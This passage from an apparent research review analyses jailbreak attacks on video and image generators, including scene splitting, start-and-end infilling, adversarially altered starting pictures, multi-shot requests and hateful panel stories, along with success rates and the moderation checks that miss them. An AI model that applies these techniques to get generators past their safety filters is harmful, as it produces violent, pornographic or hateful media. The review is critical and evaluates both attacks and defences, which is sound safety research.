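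In the same data, dividing a prompt that has already been paraphrased raises the rate from 30.0% to 42.7% on Veo 2 and from 42.7% to 56.4% on Hailuo. Both increases are larger than sampling error would explain. Averaged over prompts with and without paraphrase, division adds 8.6 points on Veo 2 (range 2.3 to 14.9) and 13.2 points on Hailuo (range 6.6 to 19.7). Paraphrase, averaged the same way, adds 0.9 and 2.3 points, and neither increase is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues therefore have good grounds for calling division the key ingredient, although their comparison of division alone with the original prompt on Veo 2 doesn't establish it.

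These ranges are probably a little too wide, because all four forms came from the same 220 requests and some requests are presumably easy in every form. Miller recommends comparing results request by request in such cases. This removes the variation between easy and hard requests, but it requires the individual results, not just the totals.

A single attempt at splitting is much weaker than the full method. On Veo 2, division and paraphrase together account for 9.5 of the 45 points between the original prompts and the final 78.2%. On Hailuo, they account for 15.5 of 43. The rest comes from further attempts, the revisions between them and the reuse of earlier successes. The full method needs an average of 5.54 attempts per request on Veo 2.

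### Are the scenes harmless?

Lee and colleagues tested the claim that each scene is harmless alone by using OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for harmfulness from 0 to 1. They scored the original prompts, the complete SceneSplit prompts from the final attempts on Veo 2, and the individual scenes in those prompts.

| Category | Original prompt | Whole split prompt | Average scene |
|---|---|---|---|
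| Discrimination | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Violence | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Borderline pornography | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Gore | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Pornography | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The average scene score falls in every category. But a filter that checks scenes separately would reject a prompt for its worst scene, so the right measure is each prompt's highest score, which Lee and colleagues do not report. Four scenes with an average of 0.25 could all score 0.25, or one could score 0.97 and the others 0.01.

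The paper's published examples suggest that a filter could often find something objectionable in a single scene, without connecting it to the others. One scene in the gore example describes dead bodies outright, and one in the pornography example describes a partly undressed couple. A revised scene in the paper's diagram of the method shows a visibly injured person. The misinformation example fits the theory much better, because it suggests that Mount Fuji is about to erupt, yet each of its scenes could come from an ordinary film about the area.

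The whole prompt scored higher than the average scene in four of the five categories. The moderation service may have detected some of the combined meaning, or one explicit scene may simply have raised the overall score. For pornography, the whole prompt scored 0.52, about two thirds of the original score. The paper's opening illustration shows harmfulness falling from 0.99 to 0.02, a much larger drop than the averages.

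The discrimination scores support the theory most clearly, at 0.03 for both the whole prompt and the scenes. Even there, splitting alone may not explain the low scores, because Lee and colleagues took the prompts from the end of a search that revised them after Veo 2's refusals. Scores for the first, unrevised split would have shown the effects of splitting and revision separately. The scores also come from OpenAI's service, which is only a stand-in for Google's text filter.

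### A generator without a filter

Lee and colleagues present SceneSplit mainly as a way to bypass safety filters. For a single attempt, the success rate is the product of two things:

$$\text{success rate} = P(\text{request passes}) \times P(\text{video is harmful} \mid \text{request passes}).$$

A split prompt could raise the rate by getting past the filters more often, or by producing a harmful video more often once it is past them.

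The open generator LTX-Video has no safety filter, so it can be used to test the second possibility alone. On LTX-Video, the original prompts succeeded in 41.3% of cases and SceneSplit in 82.3%. This gain of 41 points is near the middle of the range for the five commercial services, about 38 to 45 points. Evading filters can't explain the gain on LTX-Video, and it may explain only part of the gain on the commercial services.

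The contrast is most striking for pornography. Although nothing blocked the original prompts, they produced pornographic videos on LTX-Video only 15% of the time, and SceneSplit raised this to 85%. The generator evidently failed to depict what most of the original prompts described. Miao and colleagues had already observed that a weak generator can look safe for this reason. In their study, the open generators Open-Sora and Open-Sora-Plan both lacked any means of detecting unsafe content, but GPT-4o judged 58.0% of Open-Sora's videos unsafe and only 22.3% of Open-Sora-Plan's. They attribute the lower figure partly to Open-Sora-Plan's difficulty in depicting what a prompt describes.

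A prompt in several steps tells the generator more clearly what should happen and when, which may help explain SceneSplit's success. The results on Hailuo fit this explanation. Splitting the prompt, with little change to its wording, raised the success rate by 12.7 points, and Chen and colleagues list no prompt check for that service. If there is none, the improvement would have to come from the footage, which either showed the forbidden event more often or got past the output check more often.

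However, the LTX-Video result has the same weakness as the main one. SceneSplit had up to 15 attempts, and each extra attempt raised the chance of both a harmful clip and a mistake by the judge. Lee and colleagues report no single-attempt result for LTX-Video, so it is unknown how much of the 41 points comes from dividing the event. Cao and colleagues found no clear difference between split and direct prompts when they gave both the same number of attempts on the same generator and counted only harmful clips that also passed an image check.

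Filters still matter on some services. SceneSplit's success rate for pornography was 85% on LTX-Video, 55% on Veo 2 and 10% on Sora 2. Sora 2 can produce detailed videos, so its checks are a more likely explanation for the low figure than a weak generator. The checks evidently did much less against violence, for which SceneSplit's success rate on Sora 2 was 95%. This may be partly because violence is an event with a before and an after, while nudity is visible at any moment and is therefore hard to split across scenes.

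### Faces and trademarks

Lee and colleagues report that SceneSplit works poorly for public figures and for copyrighted or trademarked material, but they give no numbers. Their main experiment covers 11 categories and excludes both of these, as well as the coherent-context category. The averages of 69% to 84% therefore leave out two kinds of content for which the researchers knew the method was weak.

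Their explanation is that dividing and paraphrasing a prompt dilutes the features that identify a person or character. A split prompt for a video of a politician often produces someone else who looks vaguely similar. An event can be spread over several scenes because each step makes the next more likely, but a face has no such sequence. If the service forbade pictures of one famous museum vase instead of the breaking of vases, a user could describe its colour in one scene and its handles in another, but would probably get a different vase that matched the description. Using the museum's name for the vase would work better, but a word list can catch a name.

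Paraphrasing other content also makes the video match the original request less closely. When Lee and colleagues paraphrased more aggressively on Veo 2, the success rate went from 78.2% to 80.9%, a change well within sampling error. The average similarity between the original request and a caption of the resulting video fell from 0.531 to 0.505. They regard 0.531 as high, but the number is hard to interpret because they give no comparison with videos made from the original prompts or from unrelated ones. A fall would be expected, since milder wording also gives the generator less information about what the user wants.

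Someone who wanted a video of a public figure may not have needed SceneSplit. When Miao and colleagues tested nine generators with a subset of their benchmark in 2024, GPT-4o classified 100% of the results from Gen3 and 96.3% of those from Pika as violations of the public-figures category. Some of the prompts may have been jailbreaks rather than plain requests, since other jailbreak methods produced 752 of the 5,151 prompts in the full benchmark. But none of the nine generators had specific measures to detect public figures, although some recognised a few well-known names.

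## Actions and motion that the prompt leaves unsaid

SceneSplit describes a forbidden event step by step in milder words, while other attacks leave the event out. A user of the vase service could ask for a clip that starts with a whole vase on a table and ends with blue pieces on the floor, without describing what happens in between. A generator trained on ordinary footage will tend to show the fall, because that is how vases usually break. This is infilling, as in the earlier clip of the cat on the shelf.

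Almost every prompt leaves some details for the generator to fill in. An attacker chooses what to leave out so that the generator will probably supply the forbidden part.

### The possible middles

Chen and colleagues describe infilling as a sum over all the ways a clip could get from its start to its end. Let $a$ be the start, $b$ the end, $z$ one possible middle, and $F$ the outcome in which the clip shows what the service forbids. In simplified notation,

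$$P(F \mid a, b) = \sum_{z} P(F \mid z, a, b)\, P(z \mid a, b).$$

The last factor is the weight of a middle, meaning how likely the model finds it given both ends. The other factor is the chance that a clip with that middle shows the forbidden event. With invented numbers for the vase, the sum looks like this:

| Middle | Weight | Chance that the clip shows the vase breaking | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
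| The vase tips, falls and bursts in full view | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The vase falls, but the table partly hides the impact | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| The clip cuts straight from the whole vase to the pieces | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| The vase dissolves into pieces where it stands | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.72, so about 72% of clips would show the vase breaking. The weights only summarise what a real generator would produce over many attempts, and the generator doesn't produce such a list itself. It removes noise from all the frames together, so the end of the clip influences the middle from the first step.

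Ending the clip on pieces on the floor is risky for the attacker because an image classifier may flag them. Suppose the clip ends instead with an empty table and a woman sweeping. The generator might now give a weight of 0.35 to a fall in full view, 0.15 to a partly hidden fall, and the remaining 0.50 to either a cut or someone carrying the vase away. With the partly hidden fall counted at half, the sum drops to 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.43. If the user openly asked for the fall, the sum might be 0.95.

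Leaving out the middle therefore makes the forbidden footage less likely than an open request would, provided both requests reach the generator. The attacker accepts this because the shorter prompt is more likely to get through. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the attack's success that multiplies the chance of passing the prompt check by the chance of passing the output check. By that formula, a prompt for a vase on a sunny windowsill would be almost certain to succeed. Their experiments count only unsafe videos as successes, so the formula needs a third factor:

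$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{request passes}) \times P(F \mid \text{request passes}) \times P(\text{clip passes} \mid F, \text{request passes}).$$

If the open request passes the prompt check 10% of the time and the sweeping version passes 90% of the time, the first two factors multiply to about 0.10 for the open request and 0.38 for the sweeping version. The attack would work about four times as often with the sweeping version, even though the generator is less than half as likely to show the fall.

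Attackers can use a generator's knowledge of motion in three ways. They can describe only the start and end of an action. They can describe a movement in neutral physical terms without naming the act. With an image-to-video generator, they can supply a harmless-looking picture and a prompt that animates it.

### An action implied by its start and end

In the attack that Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, a language model reduces a forbidden request to descriptions of the first and last frames, then replaces words that a filter might catch with vaguer ones. They tested it on 700 requests, 50 from each of the 14 categories in Miao and colleagues' benchmark. The strongest competing attack was VEIL, which combines harmless-looking descriptions with indirect cues, some about sound.

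| Service | Plain requests | VEIL | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse | 28% | 45% | 52% |
| Hailuo | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| Kling | 35% | 46% | 49% |
| Seedance | 34% | 44% | 45% |

With 700 requests, sampling error could plausibly explain a difference of up to about 5 points between two of these rates. The lead over VEIL is therefore clear on Pixverse and Hailuo but not on Kling or Seedance. A clip counted as unsafe if GPT-4o flagged any of its sampled frames, so the rates measure harm visible in individual frames and don't show whether the sequence added to it.

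Chen and colleagues also tested incomplete versions of the attack, using 25 requests from each category. These are the averages over the four services:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Start and end, disguised wording | 52% |
| Start, middle and end | 31.5% |
| Start and end, undisguised wording | 21% |
| Whole event, disguised wording | 15% |

The plain requests in the main test averaged about 32%, so each half of the method did worse alone than no attack at all. This is probably because each half has a drawback. Cutting out the middle removes the clearest description of the event, and the attacker gains nothing if the remaining words still trigger the filter. Vaguer wording may pass the filter but give the generator too little direction, which a definite start and end can then restore. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, because a refusal and a harmless video both count as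 failures.

The Hailuo results make the role of the filter harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues say Hailuo has no prompt check, yet undisguised wording lowered the success rate from 60% to 24%. Either Hailuo does screen prompts, or the vaguer wording changed the footage, perhaps making it less likely to trigger the output check.

The test with a middle frame is weak evidence for the infilling theory, that the attack works because the prompt leaves out the middle. The success rate was 52% without a description of the middle and 31.5% with one, and Chen and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of the gap that the generator would otherwise fill. But they also write that an extra frame cannot substitute for the disguised wording, which suggests that the version with a middle frame lacked that wording. If so, the right comparison is with the undisguised start and end, which had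 a success rate of 21%, and describing the middle helped. Their explanation of the result is compatible with both readings.

If infilling were the main cause, the attack should raise success rates most in the sequential-action category, where the harm lies in a chain of steps. There it raised the average rate from 54% for plain requests to about 63%, a difference that could be chance with 50 requests per service. For pornography, it raised the rate from about 23% to 91%, but the rate fell to 33% with undisguised wording, so the disguise evidently accounts for much of that gain.

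The gain for sequential actions is small because the benchmark's prompts in the time-related categories are already euphemistic, which leaves little to disguise. When Cao and colleagues ran a word list over the sequential-action and coherent-context prompts, it blocked only 4.0% of them. The start-and-end structure still mattered for sequential actions, since disguised wording without it succeeded only 21% of the time.

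Peng and colleagues provide better evidence for the structure. In their attack, published in July 2026, a language model finds the forbidden event in a request and writes separate descriptions of the situations just before and just after it. Software tests these pairs mostly as text, making a video only occasionally to check the most promising ones. The two descriptions then go to the service as a single prompt.

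They also used 700 requests from the benchmark, with GPT-5 as the judge, and compared their attack with SceneSplit.

| Service | Start and end, all categories | SceneSplit, all categories | Start and end, sequential action | SceneSplit, sequential action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 69.6% | 56.0% | 76% | 72% |
| Sora 2 | 60.4% | 52.3% | 54% | 68% |
| Seedance | 61.3% | 51.4% | 66% | 66% |
| Kling v1 | 64.6% | 56.0% | 68% | 72% |

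The attack's overall lead is 8 to 14 percentage points, which Peng and colleagues report as an average relative improvement of 18.6%, or about 10 points. For sequential actions, however, the attack trailed SceneSplit on Sora 2 and Kling and tied with it on Seedance. With 50 requests per category, even the 14-point deficit on Sora 2 is within sampling error, so SceneSplit may not be better at these events. Still, the attack shows no advantage on sequential actions, even though it was designed to leave an action out of the prompt.

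Its biggest advantage over SceneSplit is again in pornography, where it averages 72% across the four services and SceneSplit averages about 36%. Infilling may contribute to this, since a sexual act can lie between two innocent situations. Results are low for public figures and copyright, between 14% and 36%, and SceneSplit is also weak there.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on Veo 3.1 by removing one part at a time. Without the start-and-end pair, the software rewrote the original request directly, and the success rate fell from 69.6% to 45.2%. Plain requests succeeded 39.2% of the time, so rewriting alone added about 6 points and the pair added another 24, far more than sampling error would explain.

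Extra attempts can't explain the difference either, because the version without the pair used more videos per request than the full method (2.97 on average against 2.46) and still did worse. Other parts of the method mattered less. Replacing the structured search with a simpler one gave 52.7%, and omitting the occasional videos gave 60.4%.

Even so, this test doesn't show whether the pair worked by producing more forbidden footage or by getting more prompts past Veo's filters. A prompt that describes a before and an after has no verb for the event, so it may look safer. Testing on an unfiltered generator could separate the two effects, as testing on LTX-Video did for SceneSplit.

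Infilling can also fail. Two generators largely skipped the god and showed the demon. Similarly, a generator given a whole vase and a swept floor may show only a woman sweeping, in which case the outcome is "passed but safe".

### Could a careful reader infer the event?

Readers can often infer an event from a description of its start and end. If a prompt describes a vase on a table, and then an empty table and a woman sweeping, anyone can guess that the vase broke. If the guess is that easy, the prompt as a whole isn't harmless, and the attack works only on checks that miss obvious implications.

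The formula for infilling supports this objection. The attack needs $P(F \mid a, b)$ to be high, and a reader whose knowledge of the world roughly matches what the generator has learned can estimate that probability from the same words. A breakage is likely if there are pieces on the floor at the end, but there is little reason to expect one if the vase is still on the table. An attacker therefore can't make the generator likely to fill in the event and also hide it from every such reader.

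Peng and colleagues rely on this. To judge a pair without making a video, they have a language model infer the missing event from the two descriptions, then measure how harmful that event is and how closely it resembles the original request. A pair scores well only if the model can reconstruct something like the forbidden event, so the attack favours prompts whose hidden meaning a language model can detect.

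The services still accepted many of these prompts. In the search, a moderation model called Llama Guard 3 stood in for the service's prompt check and checked the two descriptions separately. The real service received both descriptions in one text, which was enough information to make the inference. Its check either didn't connect them or connected them and still accepted the prompt.

A service has some reason to let such a prompt through. In the invented example with the broom, about 43% of the clips would show the vase breaking, so rejecting every such prompt would stop more harmless clips than harmful ones. Many users who write about sweeping also have no interest in broken vases. In addition, the rule concerns what the footage shows. A reader can be nearly certain that a vase broke and still not know whether the camera will show it, because films often cut from the moment before an accident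 to its aftermath.

For the most explicit endings, neither point helps the service much. If the prompt ends with pieces on the floor, the clip most likely shows the forbidden fall, and a language model that knows the rule should be able to infer that. Zou and colleagues built a defence on this kind of inference but did not test it against start-and-end attacks.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that these prompts contain no sign of harm. Each description may be harmless alone, but together they have to point to the event, or the generator would not show it. A less revealing ending makes the prompt harder to reject fairly, but it also makes the generator less likely to produce the forbidden clip.

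### Harm in a described movement

A prompt can describe every moment of an event without naming the event. For example, a prompt for a vase being knocked off a shelf and breaking might describe a sleeve moving along the shelf, the vase leaning past the edge, its downward motion, and blue shapes spreading over the tiles. Both the reader and the generator have to infer from these movements that the vase has fallen and broken.

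*TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts of this kind from the position of a developer who audits a video model before release. The developer has more freedom than an ordinary attacker because they can generate as many videos as needed and use other models to judge each prompt and clip. The goal is to collect failures that the developer can use to make the model safer. He and colleagues presented the system at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

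In their system, a language model writes test prompts, the video model under audit turns them into clips, and a third model, which can interpret both pictures and text, revises the prompts that fail. He and colleagues first trained the prompt writer on examples that present an event as a series of plain descriptions in time order. They then trained it further with feedback on whether its text looked safe and whether the resulting video matched the forbidden event. For a prompt $p$ and a video model $\mathcal{M}$, a test finds a failure when

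$$\Phi_P(p) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi_V(\mathcal{M}(p)) = 1,$$

where $\Phi_P$ is a judge of the text and $\Phi_V$ a judge of the video, and 1 means unsafe.

The tests used 390 forbidden requests, 65 in each of six categories, on two open generators. The system obtained harmful videos for 82.3% of the requests on HunyuanVideo and 80.5% on Wan 2.2. The best competing method, FLIRT, which automates attacks and was developed for image generators, reached 57.2% and 56.4%. As a control, GPT-4o also judged videos made from ordinary prompts with no harmful purpose. It labeled 2.6% and 2.3% of them harmful, so it wasn't simply flagging most videos.

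The main success rates count only the video judge's verdict and leave out the condition on the text, but the separately reported text results allow a rough correction. On HunyuanVideo, three text detectors each passed between 95.6% and 96.7% of the system's prompts. Together they flagged at most 11.2% of the prompts, even if no two flagged the same one, so at least 71% of the requests met both conditions. One detector passed only 51.4% of FLIRT's prompts, so at most 51.4% of its requests could have met both. None of the other rivals could have exceeded 53%. The system therefore still leads under the stricter definition, and its lead may well be larger.

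Revision accounts for part of the high success rates. He and colleagues tested five generators, including the commercial Veo 3.1, Hailuo 2.3 and Ray 2, and found success rates of 57% to 71% before any revision and 83% to 95% after eight rounds. Each round improves the prompt, but it also generates a new video, which gives the attack another chance to succeed by luck.

Luck is unlikely to explain everything, because the prompts also worked on generators they had not been tuned for. He and colleagues submitted prompts tuned on each of the five generators to the other four. The success rate averaged 76.4% over the 20 combinations and never fell below 68.5%. Each of those clips was new, and the generators came from different companies, so the prompts probably draw on associations between words and movement that many generators share. The system also worked without forbidden requests to start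 from, with success rates of 79.2% on HunyuanVideo and 76.9% on Wan 2.2.

On HunyuanVideo, the attack succeeded on 61 of 65 violence requests and 29 of 65 pornography requests. The start-and-end attacks show no similar gap. The difference fits an attack based on movement, because a neutral description of how bodies and objects move can specify a blow quite precisely but specifies nudity poorly.

Still, none of the controls in the main experiments isolates movement. He and colleagues compare their complete system with other complete methods, but not with a version that uses equally mild and detailed wording and leaves out the time order. They also do not shuffle the resulting frames. One of their published examples concerns a stabbing, which an image classifier might well recognise in a single frame. The word "temporal" in the system's full name, Temporal-aware Automated Red-teaming, describes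 how it writes prompts, and the harm in the videos may often be visible in one frame.

Cao and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. Their search rewrites a forbidden request as gradual motion. It rewards clips that a judge finds harmful as a whole but whose sampled frames pass an image check. On new clips from LTX-Video, the rewritten prompts succeeded at least once in four attempts for 44.2% of sequential-action requests, compared with 32.7% for the unchanged prompts. With 52 requests, that difference could easily be chance. Across all the requests they tested, including those in the coherent-context category, the judge's average harm score was almost the same for the rewritten prompts (0.214) and the unchanged ones (0.220).

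This is compatible with the results from HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.2, because Cao and colleagues used a different generator, a much smaller search and a stricter condition on the frames. Their starting prompts also already described sequences, while the 390 requests covered categories such as gore and self-harm that need no sequence. Rewriting an event as movement may help a lot when the original request is blunt but very little when it is already a chain of mild steps.

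There is firmer evidence that the movement in a clip can make it harmful. Playing a video backwards changes the action it shows, so a vase falling to pieces appears to assemble itself. Participants in the study by Cao and colleagues found the videos far less harmful in reverse, and the judge model's average harm score fell from 0.68 to 0.40.

### Movement applied to a starting picture

An image-to-video generator lets the user split an event between an image and a text prompt. A photograph of a vase near the edge of a shelf is harmless, and so is a sentence about a cat walking along the shelf and rubbing against whatever it meets, but together they are likely to produce a video of the vase breaking. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests such combinations by pairing starting frames from existing images and videos with text prompts, where the potential for unsafe footage arises from the pairing.

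*TempJail* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that uses a picture and a text, but the starting picture only looks harmless. The attacker alters an ordinary picture so that a viewer still sees the original scene, while its numerical features, which image models rely on, move closer to those of a picture of the forbidden content. A neutral text then describes how the scene develops. In the vase example, a person would see a peaceful shelf in the photograph, but its features would be closer to those of a picture of a broken vase.

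They tested 700 requests from the benchmark on four commercial services and had both GPT-5.2 and people judge the videos.

| Service | GPT-5.2 | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kling | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| Seedance | 58.6% | 58.8% |
| Veo | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| PixVerse | 65.5% | 65.1% |

The averages agree to within half a point, which makes it unlikely that an oversensitive model inflated the rates. Similar averages don't prove the judges agreed about individual videos, since disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. But the judges' rates also stay within about 3 points of each other in nearly every category.

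The attack was most successful in the three time-related categories, with success rates of 81.5% to 91.5% on every service, as scored by GPT-5.2. For pornography, it reached only 8.5% on Seedance and 34% on PixVerse. Unlike the start-and-end attacks, this attack works best in the categories that a theory about time would predict.

Lu and colleagues also tested weaker variants, which show more about the role of movement than the main experiments with text alone do. The table averages the results from the two kinds of judge and gives the range across the four services.

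| Variant | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The original forbidden description, without disguise | 3% to 6% |
| An openly forbidden starting picture | 29% to 36% |
| The altered picture, with text that ignores the order of events | 14% to 20% |
| The altered picture, with text that follows the order of events | 37% to 42% |
| The full attack, which also uses a fixed sentence pattern | 59% to 65% |

With the altered picture, text that followed the order of events succeeded more than twice as often as text that ignored it, so the picture alone doesn't explain the attack's success. The fixed sentence pattern added about another 20 points. Part of that gain may come from clearer instructions about who does what, which would help with any video, harmful or not.

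Lu and colleagues report no variant that pairs the same text with an unaltered harmless picture. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how often movement turns a truly innocent picture into forbidden footage, and how often the generator recovers content that the attackers hid in the picture. In the second case, the forbidden content comes mostly from the attackers rather than from the generator filling in what the prompt omits. That calls for a different remedy, such as checking images for signs of tampering.

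The attackers also found a limit to how much a generator can fill in. In one trial, they made the starting picture from the first part of a long story and used the rest as the text prompt, with no further preparation. The story involved several people and a change of place, and the generator failed to follow it. A plot is harder to complete than a fall from a shelf, which involves one object and lasts a second or two. The generator has to keep track of who is present and why they move, and there are far more possibilities for what could plausibly happen between the beginning and the end.

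*The Price of Consistency*, from September 2026, describes a related attack, DIVA, that uses newly generated pictures without hidden alterations. A language model divides the request into a still scene and a movement, an image generator makes the scene, and the video service animates it. In a test of 280 requests per service, DIVA succeeded on 77.5% with Grok Imagine, 75.4% with Hailuo 2.3 and 62.1% with Sora 2. SceneSplit's rates in the same test were 65.0%, 61.1% and 58.2%, so DIVA's lead on Sora 2 is within sampling error.

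*The Price of Consistency* attributes this to the generator having less freedom when it starts from a picture, because every later frame has to stay consistent with that picture. In a comparison on an open version of Wan 2.2 that accepts pictures, ten clips made from the same request differed much less when the generator also received a picture (a caption divergence of 0.27, against 0.57 with text alone). In the infilling formula, the picture concentrates the weight on fewer middles, and if the scene already leads towards the forbidden event, most of those middles contain it.

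The same generator produced these results with different inputs:

| Input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original request as text | 57.6% |
| Movement text alone | 55.4% |
| Picture alone | 53.4% |
| Scene and movement, both as text | 65.4% |
| Picture and movement text | 73.7% |
| Movement text with an unrelated picture | 28.6% |

The best comparison is between the two versions that contain both scene and movement. Replacing the description of the scene with a picture of it raised the success rate by about 8 points, a moderate gain but more than sampling error would explain with 700 requests. Describing both parts in words already worked better than the original request. An unrelated picture halved the success rate of the movement text, presumably because the generator kept to a scene in which the movement made no sense.

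The picture-only result weakens the claim that the attack starts from harmless material. More than half of the pictures led to a harmful video even without text describing movement. Either the generator completed the event from the scene alone, or many of the pictures were already objectionable. LLaVA-Guard, an image moderation model, accepted 77.6% of the pictures and flagged the rest.

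## Shots requested one at a time

A careful reader can infer a broken vase from a prompt that describes a whole vase and a woman sweeping, but only because both descriptions are in the same prompt. If the user requests the two shots separately, neither request implies that the vase broke, so a check that examines each request alone can miss it even if it interprets every request correctly.

### Three ways to make one film

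Suppose a user of the vase service wants the growing crack as three shots: the whole vase, the thin crack, and the crack from rim to foot. The cuts between them may not weaken the harm much, since participants in Cao and colleagues' study reacted almost as strongly to still frames shown in order as to video.

The user could submit a storyboard, which is a list of shots that the service turns into one clip. They could also request the shots one at a time, with each request building on the last, or make three unrelated clips and join them in an editor on their own computer.

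| Arrangement | What the service has | What a check would have to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Storyboard | All three descriptions and the finished clip | Nothing beyond the request |
| Linked requests | One new description at a time, plus any stored history | The session's earlier prompts and footage, in order |
| Separate requests | Three harmless-looking prompts and three harmless-looking clips | Everything the account has made |

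A storyboard poses much the same problem as several scenes in one prompt, because the service has the whole story.

When a user requests shots separately, remembering every request isn't enough, because the service doesn't know which clips the user will join. Someone with 20 clips can make 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different three-clip sequences. Some of these might show a vase breaking that the user never intended, for example if an antiques seller has clips of both intact and cracked vases. A user can also spread the requests over several accounts or companies, so no service has the full set.

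Separate requests also have a drawback for the attacker, because the generator produces a different vase each time and the combined clips don't show any one vase breaking. To keep the same vase, the user has to supply a picture of it with each request, and the service could detect the repeated picture. An insult made by showing a group of people and then vermin doesn't have this problem, because the two clips need nothing in common.

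### Storyboards, extensions and saved frames

Current products support all three arrangements. According to Kling AI's *Kling Video 3.0 Director Mode*, the video service Kling can produce up to six shots in one generation, with a maximum length of 15 seconds, and has an automatic mode that chooses the transitions. Adobe's Firefly app offers a newer version, Kling 4.0, which also supports multi-shot video.

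Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November 2026. It generates 15 seconds of video at once (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*), and users can try it in Google's video tools Flow and Vids (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). OpenAI's Sora has left the market, at least for now. OpenAI closed the app and set developers' access to end five months later, on 24 September 2026 (OpenAI, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*), though the headline of The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* suggests a return.

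Clip extension, which adds footage to the end of an existing clip, now carries a story from one request to the next much better than it used to. In 2025, Flow's version used only the last 24 frames of the earlier clip, according to Google Labs. Android Authority's *Google Flow just got much better at turning ideas into finished videos* (2026) reports that Omni 1.1 Flash, released in August 2026, uses up to 10 seconds. The user can add 10 seconds at a time, up to a total of 40.

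Ten seconds of context may still be too little for a check. A 10-second clip needs three extensions to reach 40 seconds. In the third, the generator uses seconds 20 to 30 as context and adds seconds 30 to 40. A check with the same context could not compare the ending with the first 20 seconds, when the vase was still whole. Checking the entire extended video would avoid this.

Google already stores much of what such a check would need. When a developer continues an earlier request, an identification number links the two, and Google's server retrieves the earlier inputs and outputs. Google stores this data for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others, according to its *Interactions API* guide. Paying customers can shorten this to 7, 14 or 28 days, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). Developers can also switch storage off, but then later requests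 can't be linked to earlier ones.

Google lets users continue a video of up to 10 seconds by uploading it as a new file, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The service then has the earlier footage but not necessarily the prompts behind it. Google doesn't say whether its safety filters take earlier requests into account.

Flow also lets users save a frame from one clip as the first frame of the next. Users can arrange and trim clips in its Scenebuilder tool, then download the result. Google runs safety checks on videos that users upload to Flow. It could in principle also check an assembled scene when a user downloads it, because it then has the clips in their final order.

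### Hateful stories from ordinary-looking pictures

The closest direct evidence on stories made over several requests concerns still images. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (August 2026), Leng, Chu and colleagues tested whether image generators would produce a hateful picture story one panel at a time. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can't change the model. The attacker sends one request per panel in a single chat, may supply the first picture, and can adapt each request to the results so far. The attacker aims to make each prompt and picture look harmless while the complete story conveys hatred of a group.

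They illustrate the idea with a Nazi children's book from 1936. One picture shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later picture, the couple are poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. The accusation that he enriched himself by ruining them comes from the contrast between the pictures.

Leng and colleagues drew their test stories from 4,151 posts on a politics board of the web forum 4chan. Two annotators kept only posts whose meaning depended on the connection between at least two parts, and they considered whether removing or reordering a part would change that meaning. This resembles the removal and shuffle tests, but applied to the posts rather than to finished pictures. A second round selected for harm to a group, and nine stories about the sexual exploitation of minors were excluded, which left 55. Fifty of these target social groups, and five are dark distortions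 of children's stories.

The researchers rewrote each story by hand as two to five descriptions of ordinary-looking scenes. They prepared every story in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, which made 330 versions, and ran each version three times on five image generators. If a generator refused a panel, they sent the same prompt once more. Two people then judged each complete story, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 95.2% of the stories.

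| Generator | Complete stories, out of 990 attempts | Share of complete stories judged hateful | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 968 | 80.4% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 935 | 97.9% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 945 | 98.6% | 94% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 940 | 82.9% | 79% |
| GPT Image 2 | 929 | 99.0% | 93% |

Leng and colleagues emphasise the share of complete stories. The last column, calculated from their figures, corresponds to an attack success rate. Even by that measure, the generators produced a hateful story in about four out of five attempts or more, without any search for better wording.

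Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 produced hateful stories 96.9% and 99.0% of the time in English, but only 64.3% and 66.1% of the time in Chinese. The lower rates don't mean that the generators were safer, because both often garbled the Chinese writing in signs and speech bubbles, and the story lost its point.

This also shows that many of the stories depended heavily on words inside the pictures, which raises doubts about whether every panel was harmless alone. In one published example, a newsreader holds up a photograph of a cat, calls it a pet in Europe, and then calls it food in China. If the photograph is still visible in the last panel, that panel comes close to conveying the racist stereotype by itself. The low refusal rates suggest that the services detected little harm in single panels, but Leng and colleagues report no human ratings of panels shown alone, so the study doesn't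 establish how many stories are harmful only as a sequence.

### Checking the story before and after it is complete

Leng and colleagues then tested checks that consider the panels together. They used 969 hateful stories from the three newer generators and 990 harmless stories that closely resembled them, so a check couldn't succeed just by reacting to the people or the setting. In one pair, the harmless version replaces a hunter who makes a dehumanising remark about three Black children with a friendly park ranger who talks about hiking.

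One kind of check runs before each new picture. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, reads everything the user has submitted so far and ends the session if it detects a hateful story. The other kind judges the finished pictures, either merged into one image or as a series.

| Check | Input | Hateful stories caught | Harmless stories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, before each picture | All prompts so far | 97.3% | 1.8% |
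| Gemini, before each picture | User's first picture and all prompts so far | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini, describing the story before judging it | Merged | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini, describing the story before judging it | Separate | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained for this task | Separate | 78.9% | 5.9% |
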